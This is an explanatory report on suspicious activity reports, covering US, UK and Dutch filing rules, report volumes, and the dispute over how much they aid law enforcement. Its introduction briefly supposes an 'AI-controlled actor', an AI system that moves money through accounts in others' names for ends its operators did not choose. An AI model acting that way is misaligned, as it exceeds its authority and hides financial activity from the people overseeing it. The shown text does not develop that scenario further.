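# Suspicious activity reports: how many are filed, how few lead to enforcement, and whether they could expose an AI-controlled actor

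## How suspicious activity reporting works and how many reports are filed

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other firm tells the authorities that it suspects a customer or transaction is linked to crime. The firm sends it to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which analyses such reports and passes them on to police, tax investigators and other agencies. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and the British one is the UKFIU, part of the National Crime Agency. Most countries have an FIU. The Egmont Group, the international network of these units, had 182 members in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*.

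Governments require banks to report suspicious activity because people who want to spend or hide the proceeds of crime usually need a bank at some point, and the bank sees the payments long before investigators do. In the United States, the duty to report rests on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which began as a 1970 statute and which Congress has extended several times. The suspicious activity report (SAR) itself dates from April 1996. Firms had filed more than 47 million SARs by April 2026, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars in *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

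American firms now file close to five million suspicious activity reports a year, but only a small share can be linked to an investigation, a conviction or a seizure. Critics conclude that most of the effort is wasted. Defenders reply that the reports form a database that is valuable when someone searches it. The dispute also bears on the newer question of whether the same system would expose an AI-controlled actor, meaning an AI system that uses accounts in the name of a person or company to hold or move money for ends its operators did not choose.

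### From a payment to a search

Suppose a small furniture importer has a bank account in Ohio. In a normal month, a dozen shops pay its invoices. Then, in one week in March, fourteen strangers send it a total of $38,000, and by Friday the company has sent nearly all of it to a cryptocurrency exchange. The bank's transaction monitoring software, which compares payments with rules, models or a customer's expected behaviour, raises an alert.

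The alert could also have started with a person. US bank regulators write common guidance for their examiners through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists employee tips, law enforcement inquiries and other referrals alongside monitoring software as sources of alerts. It divides the rest of the bank's work into managing alerts, deciding whether to report, completing and filing the form, and watching for continuing activity. A failure at any stage can undermine the others.

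An analyst at the bank reviews the alert. She compares the week's payments with what the importer told the bank when opening the account, and she may ask the company for invoices. Reviewers close most alerts without filing a report. FFIEC expects banks to have procedures for documenting decisions not to file, and it warns them against setting the volume of alerts solely to suit their existing staff. In the importer's case, no invoices arrive and the senders have no visible connection with furniture, so the bank decides to file, which it can do without proof of wrongdoing.

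The form has five parts (FinCEN, 2026). Part I identifies the subject, with names, addresses and account or identity numbers. Part II covers the suspicious activity, including its dates and amounts, and has optional fields for technical traces such as IP addresses, suspicious email addresses and malware signatures. Part III identifies the institution where the activity took place, and Part IV gives a contact at the filing institution. Part V is the narrative, in which the bank explains why the payments looked suspicious. The bank can attach one spreadsheet file of up to a megabyte. It keeps all other evidence for five years and hands it over if the authorities ask.

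The narrative is important because it is the only free-text summary on the form. *Bank Secrecy Act*, archived guidance for examiners, tells banks to cover who, what, when, where and why, and notes that some file disorganised narratives or leave the space blank. If the narrative doesn't explain the transactions, an investigator has to work out again what the bank's analyst already knew.

The report then enters FinCEN's database, which 464 federal, state and local agencies can search through a web tool called BSA Search, so FinCEN does not have to forward the report to anyone. Eight months later, a tax investigator examining the exchange account might search for the importer's name and find the report, which names the fourteen senders. If nobody ever searches for any of these people or accounts, the report may never be read.

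FinCEN counted 2.52 million searches through the web tool in fiscal 2025 and another 61.38 million by certain federal agencies whose own systems connect to the data. The combined 63.9 million includes every query, whether or not it returned anything, so it does not show how many reports were useful.

### The duty to file in the United States

The duty to file reports covers banks, casinos, securities and futures brokers, mutual funds, insurers, residential mortgage lenders and money services businesses (firms that transmit or convert money). FinCEN has postponed the start date for investment advisers to January 2028.

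For most of these firms the duty begins when a transaction, or several added together, reaches $5,000. For money services businesses the usual figure is $2,000. The firm must report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of the following:

- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise money that does;
- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the BSA's own requirements, for instance by splitting a cash deposit into smaller ones;
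- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for that customer, and the firm knows of no reasonable explanation after looking at the facts;
- the customer is using the firm to facilitate crime.

"Reason to suspect" also applies to a firm that suspected nothing but had facts that should have made it suspicious. Under the ground about unexplained transactions, a firm doesn't need a theory of a crime. The importer's payments qualify because they make no sense for a furniture company, and the Ohio bank does not have to decide whether the importer is laundering money from fraud or drugs or has itself been scammed.

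Banks must also report when they believe that they were the victim of a federal crime or were used to commit one. The duty applies to amounts of $5,000 or more if they can identify a suspect, and $25,000 or more even if they cannot. If the suspect is one of their own directors or employees, they must report any amount.

The firm has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect on that day, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one, for a limit of 60. A bank that first notices a March payment in June can therefore still file on time in July. For matters that need immediate attention, such as terrorist financing or an ongoing laundering scheme, the firm must also telephone law enforcement at once.

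Many firms file another report when suspicious activity continues. Under FinCEN's long-standing guidance, a bank that detects suspicious activity on day 0 and files on day 30 would review the next 90 days and file a continuing report by day 150. FinCEN revised this guidance in April 2026, so firms may still follow that timetable but can rely on their ordinary monitoring instead of carrying out a separate review after each report. In the same revision, FinCEN said that cash transactions near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a SAR. Firms must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything looks suspicious.

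Federal law forbids a firm that files a report from telling anyone involved in the transaction about it. Government employees who know of the report face a similar ban, except when carrying out their official duties. The obvious purpose is to keep a suspect from emptying the account or destroying records. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking agencies in September, clarifies that banks may discuss suspicious payments with a customer, and may say that they are closing an account over suspected fraud, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists. The law's safe harbour also bars lawsuits against a firm for filing a report, even a voluntary one.

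### Five kinds of report

The American SAR is one national version of a common idea, and the versions differ more than their names suggest.

In the United Kingdom, the duty to report comes from criminal law. Ferwerda explains in *Collection of statistics*, a pre-Brexit chapter on EU anti-money-laundering policy, that the main British laundering offences apply to everybody and that a person who wants a defence against them has to report. Almost anyone can therefore file a British SAR. Private individuals sent 477 through the UKFIU's new reporting portal in the year to March 2025. A British SAR can also describe an activity that involves no particular payment, such as opening an account.

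A defence against money laundering request (DAML) is a British SAR in which a firm asks for consent before going ahead with a suspect transaction. The authorities can refuse, which gives them a chance to stop the money from moving. An ordinary SAR, in Britain or America, includes no such request, and the payment may have gone through long before the authorities receive the report.

Most EU countries, like the international standards, use the term suspicious transaction report (STR). An STR usually concerns a particular transaction, but Ferwerda found that several countries, including Italy and Portugal, also accept reports about activity. Poland has used both STRs, for a single suspicious transaction, and SARs, for a suspicion that arises only from a series of transactions.

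Firms in the Netherlands file a broader category of report, the unusual transaction report, which becomes "suspicious" only when the Dutch unit, FIU-the Netherlands, analyses it and declares it so. Many of these reports involve no suspicion, because a firm must report any transaction that crosses a fixed threshold for its sector, such as a credit card payment above €15,000. These threshold reports are more like American CTRs than SARs. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) attributes 60% of the year's reports to such thresholds and 40% to a firm's own suspicion.

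### Why national totals do not compare

Ferwerda identifies six ways in which European reporting systems differ. Some cover only cash, or only transactions. They require different levels of suspicion and set different money thresholds. They also define a transaction differently, and only some count attempted transactions. Finally, some count each payment separately, while others combine a whole laundering operation into one report.

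That last difference alone can change a total a hundredfold. FIU-the Netherlands gives the example of a criminal who takes €100,000 from one victim in 100 transfers of €1,000. Dutch rules allow one bank to cover all the transfers in a single report and another to file 100 reports.

Differences in legal wording have a similarly large effect on the number of reports. In 2004 the Danish unit received 413 reports and the Hungarian unit 14,120. Danish firms had to report when they suspected laundering connected with an offence that carried at least a year in prison, while Hungarian law required firms to report any "data, facts or circumstances indicating money laundering". The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and grades countries against them, still treated Denmark's low count as a shortcoming and lowered its mark. In 2010 it similarly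 compared Germany's 7,312 reports for 2008 with Britain's 210,524. German firms needed firmer grounds to report than British firms did, and had to report only transactions.

Published numbers are sometimes wrong. Ferwerda noticed that the EU's statistical office listed 13 reports for Hungary in 2007, when the Hungarian unit had received 9,480. Hungarian officials thought the 13 were probably the cases the unit had forwarded to the police. Ferwerda proposed counting the people and money that appear in reports instead of the reports themselves. That would help with bundling, but the same money could still be counted twice. FIU-the Netherlands points out that if someone buys €100,000 of cryptocurrency and then spends it, two reports can show €200,000.

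### How many reports, and from whom

According to FinCEN's review, American firms filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. (The US fiscal year ends in September.) They also filed 21.5 million CTRs in 2025, more than four for every SAR.

Forvis Mazars, also citing FinCEN, gives a lower American count of 4.105 million SARs for calendar 2025. The three-month difference between the two years is too small to explain the gap of about 700,000. In *SARs Report for 2024*, Simons (2025) asked Jim Richards, a former head of financial crimes risk management at Wells Fargo, about the same discrepancy. Richards said the lower series counts only original reports and leaves out amended, corrected and continuing ones, which he estimated would add 20% to 22%.

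Richards's explanation fits the figures for 2023 well, when the lower count was 3.81 million and the higher was 4.6 million, but for 2025 the gap is nearer 17%. His account is harder to reconcile with FinCEN's own documents. The lower series appears to come from FinCEN's public query tool. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020) describes that tool without mentioning a restriction to original reports. It attributes discrepancies to blank or unknown fields, which the tool leaves out, and to when FinCEN refreshes the data. It also says that the statistics are based on each report's unique number. FinCEN elsewhere tells filers that a corrected report receives a new number, so it seems the count should include corrections. Richards is an informed practitioner and may well be right, but FinCEN has not given this explanation itself.

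The lower count rose by 8% in 2025 and the higher one by roughly 2%, so the choice of series affects the growth rate as well as the total.

Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million of the 4.105 million reports, or 53%. According to Simons, the other large source is money services businesses, which include PayPal and Venmo, while casinos, insurers, lenders and securities firms file the rest. In 2025, banks and credit unions most often cited suspicion about the source of funds, followed by transactions with no apparent lawful purpose and cash transactions below the CTR threshold. Cheque fraud fell to fifth after three years as the most common reason.

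The UKFIU received 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025. Banking accounted for 83.7% of them, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. That category includes building societies and 141,457 reports from electronic money and payment firms. Other financial services made up 10.1% and cryptocurrency exchanges 1.6%. Solicitors filed about 2,200 reports and estate and letting agents 890, which is very few given how much property money passes through the two trades.

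Of the British total, 57,666 were DAMLs, about one in fifteen. The proportion varies by trade. Among reports submitted through the new portal, 5% of those from fully licensed banks asked for consent, compared with 59% of those from solicitors. Presumably solicitors tend to become suspicious partway through a sale, while banks more often notice a pattern after the payments have gone through.

The Netherlands files the most reports in Europe for a country of its size, and its totals vary the most from year to year. FIU-the Netherlands received 2.33 million unusual transaction reports in 2023, 3.48 million in 2024 and 3.06 million in 2025. France, with nearly four times the population, received just over 211,000 suspicious transaction reports in 2024 (McLoone, 2025, *211K Suspicious Transaction Reports Filed In France In 2024*).

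| Dutch filers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service providers | 1,010,385 | 1,416,103 | 1,386,790 |
| Banks | 672,085 | 534,103 | 630,461 |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 219,566 | 578,312 | 327,826 |
| Credit card companies | 10,771 | 421,189 | 191,008 |
| All others | 421,360 | 534,666 | 519,277 |
| Total | 2,334,167 | 3,484,373 | 3,055,362 |

Few of these changes in the number of reports are clearly connected to the amount of crime. Credit card companies filed 39 times as many reports in 2024 because the Dutch central bank told them to report every form of fraud, including old cases. Banks filed fewer reports that year because one bank began bundling payments it had previously reported separately, which cut its reports from 500,000 to 220,000, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* (2025). Cryptocurrency exchanges filed more reports in 2024 partly because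 rising prices pushed more transactions over the fixed reporting threshold. They filed fewer in 2025 because new EU rules abolished that threshold and freed exchanges with head offices in other member states from reporting to the Dutch unit.

Payment service providers, which process online payments for shops, are the largest Dutch filers, according to FIU-Nederland's annual review, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Most of their customers are outside the Netherlands. If a German makes an unusual purchase from an Italian web shop that uses a Dutch processor, the processor reports it to FIU-Nederland, which shares the information with Germany and Italy. In 2025, 90% of the unusual transactions these providers reported had no link with the Netherlands, compared with 51% of all Dutch reports.

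The Dutch unit declared 92,043 transactions suspicious in 2025, down from 118,408 the year before. These can include transactions reported in earlier years, because the unit keeps reports for five years and can declare an old one suspicious at any time. Dividing the 2025 figure by that year's total reports gives 3%, but this is not the share of those reports found to be suspicious. From 2027, an EU regulation will require Dutch firms to judge whether a transaction is suspicious before they report it, according to the consultancy Projective Group's *EU AML framework alert reporting obligation shifting from unusual to suspicious transactions* (2025). Figures from then on will probably not be comparable with earlier ones.

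### Three measures of what reports lead to

The number of reports filed does not measure their use. People who argue about their use rely on three other measures, and often misunderstand each other because each side has a different one in mind.

The follow-up rate is the share of reports after which the authorities contact the firm or open an inquiry. The association share is the share of investigations whose subject appears in at least one report, regardless of when the firm filed it or the investigator found it. The origination share is the share of investigations that began because of a report.

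Suppose firms in a country file 1,000 reports in a year and the authorities follow up 40 of them, a follow-up rate of 4%. Detectives there open 50 investigations. In 40 of these, the suspect's name appears somewhere in the reports, an association share of 80%. Only 5 of the 50 started from a report, an origination share of 10%. A critic could accurately say that the authorities did not follow up 96% of reports, while a defender could cite the 80% of investigations in which the suspect appeared in a report.

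Each measure has a different flaw. A follow-up rate based on what banks hear back will be too low, because some investigators read a report and never call the bank. The association share counts a report in full even if it only repeated what detectives already knew. The origination share leaves out reports that saved a case already open, for example by revealing a hidden account.

In fiscal 2025, FinCEN reports, 88.6% of the cases opened by IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, had a primary subject who appeared in at least one BSA filing, while 11.7% of IRS-CI's investigations originated from one. Both percentages include CTRs and other filings as well as SARs. SARs started 89.3% of the investigations that originated from a filing, or about 10% of all IRS-CI investigations.

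## The case that most reports are wasted

America's largest banks have complained for years that most of the reports they file are of little use to the police. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), John Court told a House subcommittee that the rules on SARs and CTRs were yielding "limited law enforcement value in a majority of filings". Court spoke for the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), an advocacy group for banks with more than $100 billion in US assets. He credited banks' information with supporting important prosecutions, but complained that routine filings occupy staff who could be looking into serious crime.

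A former investigator who now practises law at Adams & Reese similarly recalls that many SARs described cash deposits or conduct that was unusual but lawful, and that they often left out information an investigator would have needed.

### The banks' 4%

The banks' main evidence is *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 member banks with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs and 5.2 million currency transaction reports. They had over 14,000 people working on Bank Secrecy Act compliance, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. Some of the banks also recorded when law enforcement followed up on a report. At the median bank in this group, 4% of SARs led to a follow-up.

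If the 4% rate had held at all 19 banks, about 25,600 SARs would have drawn a follow-up, or one for every 625 alerts that staff reviewed. The compliance budget comes to about $94,000 for each of those SARs, although it also covered CTRs and checks on customers.

In the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024), fifteen banks put the work at 21.41 hours per SAR, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. At a follow-up rate of 4%, a bank would spend about 535 hours for each report that drew a response. One bank told BPI that its SAR programme cost more than $111 million a year, which is more than the $107.8 million FinCEN had estimated for all banks. The Bank Policy Institute's *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2021) explains part of that gap: FinCEN had left out the cost of running monitoring software and reviewing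 alerts.

The 0.16% figure is only a rough guide to what happens to an alert. BPI estimated that about 19% of alerts become full cases, but warned that it could not directly link its counts of alerts and cases. Several alerts may lead to one case, and some reports begin with an employee's tip rather than an alert.

The 4% figure has more serious weaknesses. It is the median bank's rate, so it doesn't account for how many reports each bank files. Suppose one bank files 100,000 SARs and law enforcement follows up on 10% of them, another files 5,000 with follow-up on 4%, and a third files 1,000 with follow-up on 1%. The median is 4%, but law enforcement has followed up on 9.6% of all the reports. With different banks, the median could instead overstate the overall rate.

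The 4% also misses investigators who use a report without contacting the bank, as does any rate based on what banks hear back. CTRs allow a rough check on how often this happens. On average, the banks heard back on 0.44% of their CTRs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement had accessed 5.4% of CTRs, according to a letter to FinCEN from two chairmen at the House Financial Services Committee (2026). That is about twelve times the share the banks heard back on, though the two figures cover different years and different filers, and opening a report does not make it useful. Still, investigators seem to read many more reports than they ask banks about.

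People who repeat the 4% have mostly dropped these qualifications. By 2024, BPI was describing the figure as "about 4 percent of those SARs", as if it had counted all 640,000. The House Financial Services Committee letter applies the 4% to the 4.8 million SARs of fiscal 2025, which would mean 192,000 follow-ups. But the survey covered large banks eight years earlier, and firms other than banks and credit unions now file nearly half of all SARs.

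### Estimates from police and intelligence units

Europol, the EU's police agency, does not share banks' obvious interest in lighter duties, and in 2017 it reported a similarly low rate for Europe. Banks flagged almost a million transactions in 2014 and police investigated about one in ten, according to Reuters' *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017). Europol compared national figures from 2006 to 2014, the latest year then available, and found that the proportion had hardly changed. Its director, Rob Wainwright, called this consistency "the most surprising thing". Europol asked banks for better data so that police could follow up more, and Wainwright did not conclude that banks should report less.

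Reports rose by more than two-thirds between 2006 and 2014, so at a constant 10%, the number that police investigated must have grown from roughly 60,000 to roughly 100,000. If the additional reports had been worthless, the share investigated should have fallen, unless police had also become more willing to open investigations.

Europol's average also combines very different reporting systems. Britain and the Netherlands supplied about two-thirds of the reports. Reuters gives a Dutch total of 277,000 "suspect transactions", but these were almost certainly unusual transaction reports, many of which involve no suspicion. They can't have distorted the average by much, because even if police had investigated none of the Dutch reports, the rate for the rest of the EU would have been only about 14%. Countries may also have defined investigations differently.

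No newer EU-wide rate seems to have replaced the 10%. The closest recent evidence is an Egmont Group review of European financial intelligence units. According to AMLP Forum's summary, the review found that the quality of reports was uneven and that police made limited use of the units' intelligence.

Heads of financial intelligence units (FIUs) have given a similar estimate of waste. Nick Maxwell and David Artingstall studied the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Their 2017 paper, *The Role of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships in the Disruption of Crime*, concluded that 80% to 90% of reports were not useful to active investigations. The figure comes from interviews rather than a count of reports. Past and present heads of FIUs "consistently raised"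 it, according to a passage from the study quoted in the National Law Review.

These officials saw reports from every kind of firm and had little reason to understate the value of material they used themselves, so their agreement is some evidence. But they were talking about active investigations, and a report that doesn't help any open case today may still name someone the police begin to investigate three years later.

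Critics also argue that a report can come too late even if someone reads it. Michael Shearer, a guest author for RUSI, writes in *Beyond Integrity* (2026) that the money behind most British reports is long gone, since so few of them ask for consent before a payment. He also cites research showing that professional launderers charge a median fee of only 8% or 9%, and concludes that the controls are a minor business cost for criminals. The low fee suggests that seizures are rare, because a launderer who charges 9% and has to cover any losses could not stay in business if the authorities regularly seized more than that. But it doesn't show how cheap laundering would be without controls.

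### Cato's criticism of FinCEN's figures

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, goes further than the banks in wanting Congress to repeal the whole system. Its researcher Nicholas Anthony answered FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025 with *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026). He argued that FinCEN had not measured effectiveness, had withheld data that the law requires and had ignored the cost to industry, which he put at $59 billion a year. That estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and covers financial crime work in general.

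FinCEN surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 91% of those who query the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. "Beneficiaries of a subsidy will always report that the subsidy is beneficial," Anthony wrote. He also retold a story from William Fox, a former FinCEN director, who once asked the FBI what it did with the data and was told that the database was a good place to get a suspect's verified name and address.

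FinCEN concedes part of the criticism in a footnote to its review, where it warns that survey response rates were below 80% and that it had no analysis of whether people who didn't respond differed from those who did. In January 2026, FinCEN told GAO that it had redesigned the surveys and asked its contractor for such an analysis.

In the survey, 86% of respondents said the data had helped open a new investigation or examination, while less than 12% of IRS-CI investigations began with a BSA filing. Anthony also sees a contradiction here, but both figures can be true. The survey was not confined to the IRS, and a detective who once opened a case because of a report could answer yes even if her other twenty cases began elsewhere.

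The 275 in Anthony's title is an estimate for IRS-CI alone. The agency's total for 2025 was not yet available, so he assumed 2,631 investigations, an average of earlier years. The 275 follows from FinCEN's shares for cases that began with a BSA filing and, among those, with a SAR:

2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275

His assumed total looks about right. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) refers to 1,710 investigations in a passage on CTRs. If these are the 66.8% of new cases whose main subject had a CTR, IRS-CI opened about 2,560 investigations, and about 267 of them began with a SAR.

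The comparison with 28.7 million reports is less sound, because that total includes 21.5 million CTRs and several other kinds of filing, while the 275 covers only cases that a SAR started. Comparing the 275 with the 4.8 million SARs gives one investigation for about every 17,500 SARs. That ratio still leaves out any case that the FBI, Homeland Security or local police opened because of a SAR. FinCEN did not publish what share of FBI cases began with a report. It said that 5,957 people arrested were "tied to BSA Reports", and Anthony is right that this does not show how many of the cases began that way.

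Anthony partly blames the wrong agency for the missing data. Section 6201 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires yearly statistics on how agencies use BSA reports, and he accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by not publishing them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, a review of how agencies share information with banks, explains that the section gives this job to the Justice Department. The department has written at least two reports under the section, and according to GAO the second, for fiscal 2022, contained additional statistics.

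Anthony is right about the larger gap, however. GAO found, in a report quoted by the ABA Banking Journal, that law enforcement agencies "largely do not collect such data", so FinCEN cannot give banks comprehensive feedback on which of their reports helped. GAO still wants the Attorney General to lead work on government-wide figures for the outcomes of money laundering investigations.

### Reporting without a warrant

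Anthony also objects on constitutional grounds, and this objection would hold even if most reports were useful. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's papers against unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. Yet a bank must send the government a customer's financial details on suspicion alone in a SAR, and without any suspicion in a CTR. In *Questions for the Record* (2026), Anthony calls this "warrantless surveillance". A customer named in a SAR can't contest it, because the bank isn't allowed to reveal that the report exists.

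He supports this argument with the share of IRS-CI investigations that begin with a bank's report. The case for making banks report, he says, is that crime would otherwise go unnoticed. But if nearly nine in ten investigations begin some other way, the reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a crime, when they could ask a judge for a warrant. However, an investigator seeking a warrant has to know which records to ask for. A detective who had never heard of the furniture importer's account in Ohio could not seek a warrant for it, but could find it by searching FinCEN's database.

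There is no good count of how many lawful customers appear in SARs, but BPI's 2017 survey gives a rough idea. The banks surveyed classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. They filed SARs on a median of roughly 6% of these customers, and law enforcement inquired about 0.3%. On those figures, about 95% of the high-risk customers the banks reported drew no inquiry. Some may have been criminals whom investigators had no time to pursue or looked up without calling the bank. But even if half of all SARs concerned real crime, American firms would still file more than two million a year about lawful behaviour.

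The Supreme Court has so far sided with the government, upholding the BSA's reporting rules in 1974 and deciding in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in records held by their bank. In his testimony in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), Anthony relies on a warning from Justices Powell and Blackmun that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". He argues that inflation has significantly extended the rules without a vote in Congress. The $10,000 threshold for CTRs dates from 1945, when that sum was worth about $180,000 in today's money.

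FinCEN has also lowered the threshold deliberately, ordering some businesses near the southern border to report cash transactions above $200. One small firm expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. A Texas court found that the order "likely violates the Fourth Amendment" and suspended it. FinCEN then issued a new order with a higher threshold, covering an area where 3.2 million people live.

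These examples concern CTRs, and the constitutional argument is weaker for SARs, which require some ground for suspicion. Anthony also describes harms that do not depend on the type of report. He points to police officers who used databases such as FinCEN's to stalk former partners, and to an employee of Russia's Anti-Corruption Foundation who lost her American bank account after the Russian government labelled the foundation a terrorist organisation.

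## The case that the reports are worth having

FinCEN, the FBI and IRS-CI treat the reports as a store of names, accounts and payments that investigators can search for years. On this view, a report that nobody has opened can still be useful, because its subject may turn up in a future case.

*Testimony of FinCEN Director Kenneth A. Blanco*, given to a Senate committee in November 2018, makes the argument most clearly. Blanco said the data gives investigators leads, helps them expand existing cases and alerts officials to trends. He argued that a report with no connection to a specific case is not "any less valuable", because analysts can still use it to map criminal networks and work out warning signs for banks.

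*Statement of Steven M. D'Antuono* (2018), from the same hearing, describes how the FBI uses old reports. The bureau keeps its own copy of all BSA records, which about 34,000 employees could search at the time. Its alert system checks the filings for the names, birth dates, phone numbers and email addresses of people under investigation, and emails any matches to the agent on the case. In August 2018 the FBI sent 2,356 of these alerts, based on 7,747 records.

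Suppose, two years after the Ohio bank reported the furniture importer, the FBI opens a fraud case against one of the fourteen people who had sent the importer money. The system could match his name to the old report, and the agent would learn about the importer and the other thirteen senders.

Defenders also argue that nobody can tell from the size of a payment which report will matter. D'Antuono gave examples of filings about small sums that led to investigations and prosecutions. One involved $800 wired to an Islamic State operative in Turkey. Another case began with information about deposits under $10,000 and ended with the conviction of a police lieutenant in Hawaii who had stolen $75,000 her department kept for undercover drug purchases.

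On its own, this argument would justify almost any number of reports, since any unread report might be useful one day. But FinCEN's director told a House subcommittee that the agency does not want firms to spend time and money reporting activity of "little to no value to law enforcement" (Gacki 2026, *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*). The case for the database therefore depends on how much investigators use it.

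### The figures for fiscal 2025

Agencies searched Bank Secrecy Act filings 63.9 million times that year. IRS Criminal Investigation alone ran more than 3.9 million searches and checked 94% of its cases against the filings.

There is usually something to find, since 88.6% of IRS-CI's new cases had a BSA filing on the main subject. The IRS reports that 79.7% had a SAR and 66.8% a CTR, so at least 58% must have had both. (FinCEN describes the 79.7% as a share of the cases with a filing, which would make it about 71% of all cases, but the tax agency's own announcement applies it to all investigations.)

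The share varies with the crime. In fiscal years 2023 to 2025, it was 99% in 1,394 investigations of refund fraud and other false claims, and 63% in 1,006 investigations of employment tax evasion. That may be because a fraudulent refund has to arrive in somebody's account, where a bank can notice it, while an employer who keeps payroll taxes may make no unusual payment.

Over the same three years, IRS-CI cases that used BSA filings had a 98% conviction rate and led to more than $450 million in forfeitures and nearly $500 million in restitution, according to the IRS (2026). Guy Ficco, who heads IRS-CI, called BSA data "often the first signal that something isn't right".

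The FBI publishes figures for five of its programmes:

| FBI programme | Subjects named in SARs | SARs on those subjects | Active investigations linked to SARs or CTRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised crime and drugs | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
| Transnational organised crime and foreign terrorist organisations | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
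| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |

In complex financial crime, subjects named in SARs appeared in an average of 2.7 reports each. An agent who finds one report on a suspect may therefore find another, perhaps from a bank she didn't know he used.

Besides the 5,957 people it arrested, the FBI counted 4,727 subjects indicted and 2,795 convicted who were tied to BSA reports, but the reports did not necessarily cause those outcomes.

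The share of the FBI's pending investigations whose main subjects were linked to BSA reports rose from 8.9% in 2012 to about 25% in 2017 and early 2018. It is less clear that use is still growing. Blanco told the Senate in 2018 that nearly 60% of organised crime investigations and roughly 20% of international terrorism cases used BSA data. Both shares have since fallen if the FBI's categories have stayed the same, which is uncertain.

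### What investigators would do without them

The best outside evidence is GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), which surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies about their work from 2015 to 2018. About 57% replied. GAO estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations had used BSA reports in them. At IRS-CI, the estimate was 95%.

Their answers suggest that the database is more than the address book in William Fox's story about the FBI. Among people who used the reports in investigations, 78% at least occasionally found ones that helped them identify assets to seize or return to victims, and 61% found ones that helped them drop a subject or narrow an investigation.

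GAO also asked whether users could have obtained the same information some other way. For each type of work, at least 74% said they had no alternative or only a less efficient one. Without a report, an investigator may first need surveillance or an informant to find out where a suspect banks. She then has to work with a prosecutor to subpoena that bank's records, and if those reveal a second bank, she may need another subpoena. An official at one agency said this could take weeks or months. A SAR identifies the bank at the start, and the bank must hand over the report's supporting documents without a subpoena.

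These are investigators' own judgements, and nobody timed the two routes. But they are about what would have happened without the reports, which a count of searches can't show.

GAO's review also helps explain why banks hear back so rarely. FinCEN's director said in December 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs, compared with the 4% that drew a follow-up at the median large bank. FinCEN's system registers only whether someone has viewed or downloaded a report. FBI officials told GAO that their software searches every report, including those that no agent opens. Prosecutors may receive a suspect's account records without learning that a SAR led an investigator to them.

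Some reports may go unused because the people who need them can't search for them directly. In 2018, fewer than 1% of local law enforcement agencies had direct access to the database, and 21 of the 50 largest local police departments had none. Agencies without direct access could ask for a search, but few did. FinCEN limits access to contain the cost of oversight and prevent misuse, so giving more police access would also increase the risk of the abuses Anthony describes.

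### Reading thousands of reports together

Reports can also be useful when analysts study thousands of them together. FinCEN publishes the results as financial trend analyses, which describe how a type of crime moves money and what banks should look for.

FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) draws on 67,540 reports that firms filed from 2023 to 2025, covering $4.9 billion in suspicious activity. In January 2023, FinCEN had asked firms to include a set phrase in any report about suspected smuggling across the southwest border. Its analysts later collected every report that contained the phrase or had the "Human Smuggling" box ticked, and studied them using software and manual reading. Before the box was added in 2018, investigators had to guess which words a bank might have used to describe smuggling.

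Most of these reports would look trivial on their own. Money services businesses filed 97% of them, and the median amount was $3,560. If a clerk reports that a customer in Houston sent that much to someone in Ciudad Juárez and could not show that the recipient was a relative, the police have little to investigate.

Together, though, the reports show the routes the money takes. Money orders were most often sent from Houston, Los Angeles and Dallas, and their main destinations included Ciudad Juárez, on the US border, and Tapachula, near Guatemala. In 38,683 reports, the filing firm noted that it could not verify a family connection between sender and recipient. In roughly 4,500 reports from money services businesses, nearly 7% of those businesses' total, the customer admitted that the money was meant to help smuggle a friend or relative into the country.

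Banks and credit unions filed only 2,075 of the reports, but these covered about $3 billion of the total and often described more complex arrangements. One bank found an account that had received small payments from more than 30 people. The owner moved the money into savings, then withdrew it in cash at several branches and cash machines, in amounts below the CTR threshold. The bank counted over 500 suspicious transactions worth about $68,000 in five months.

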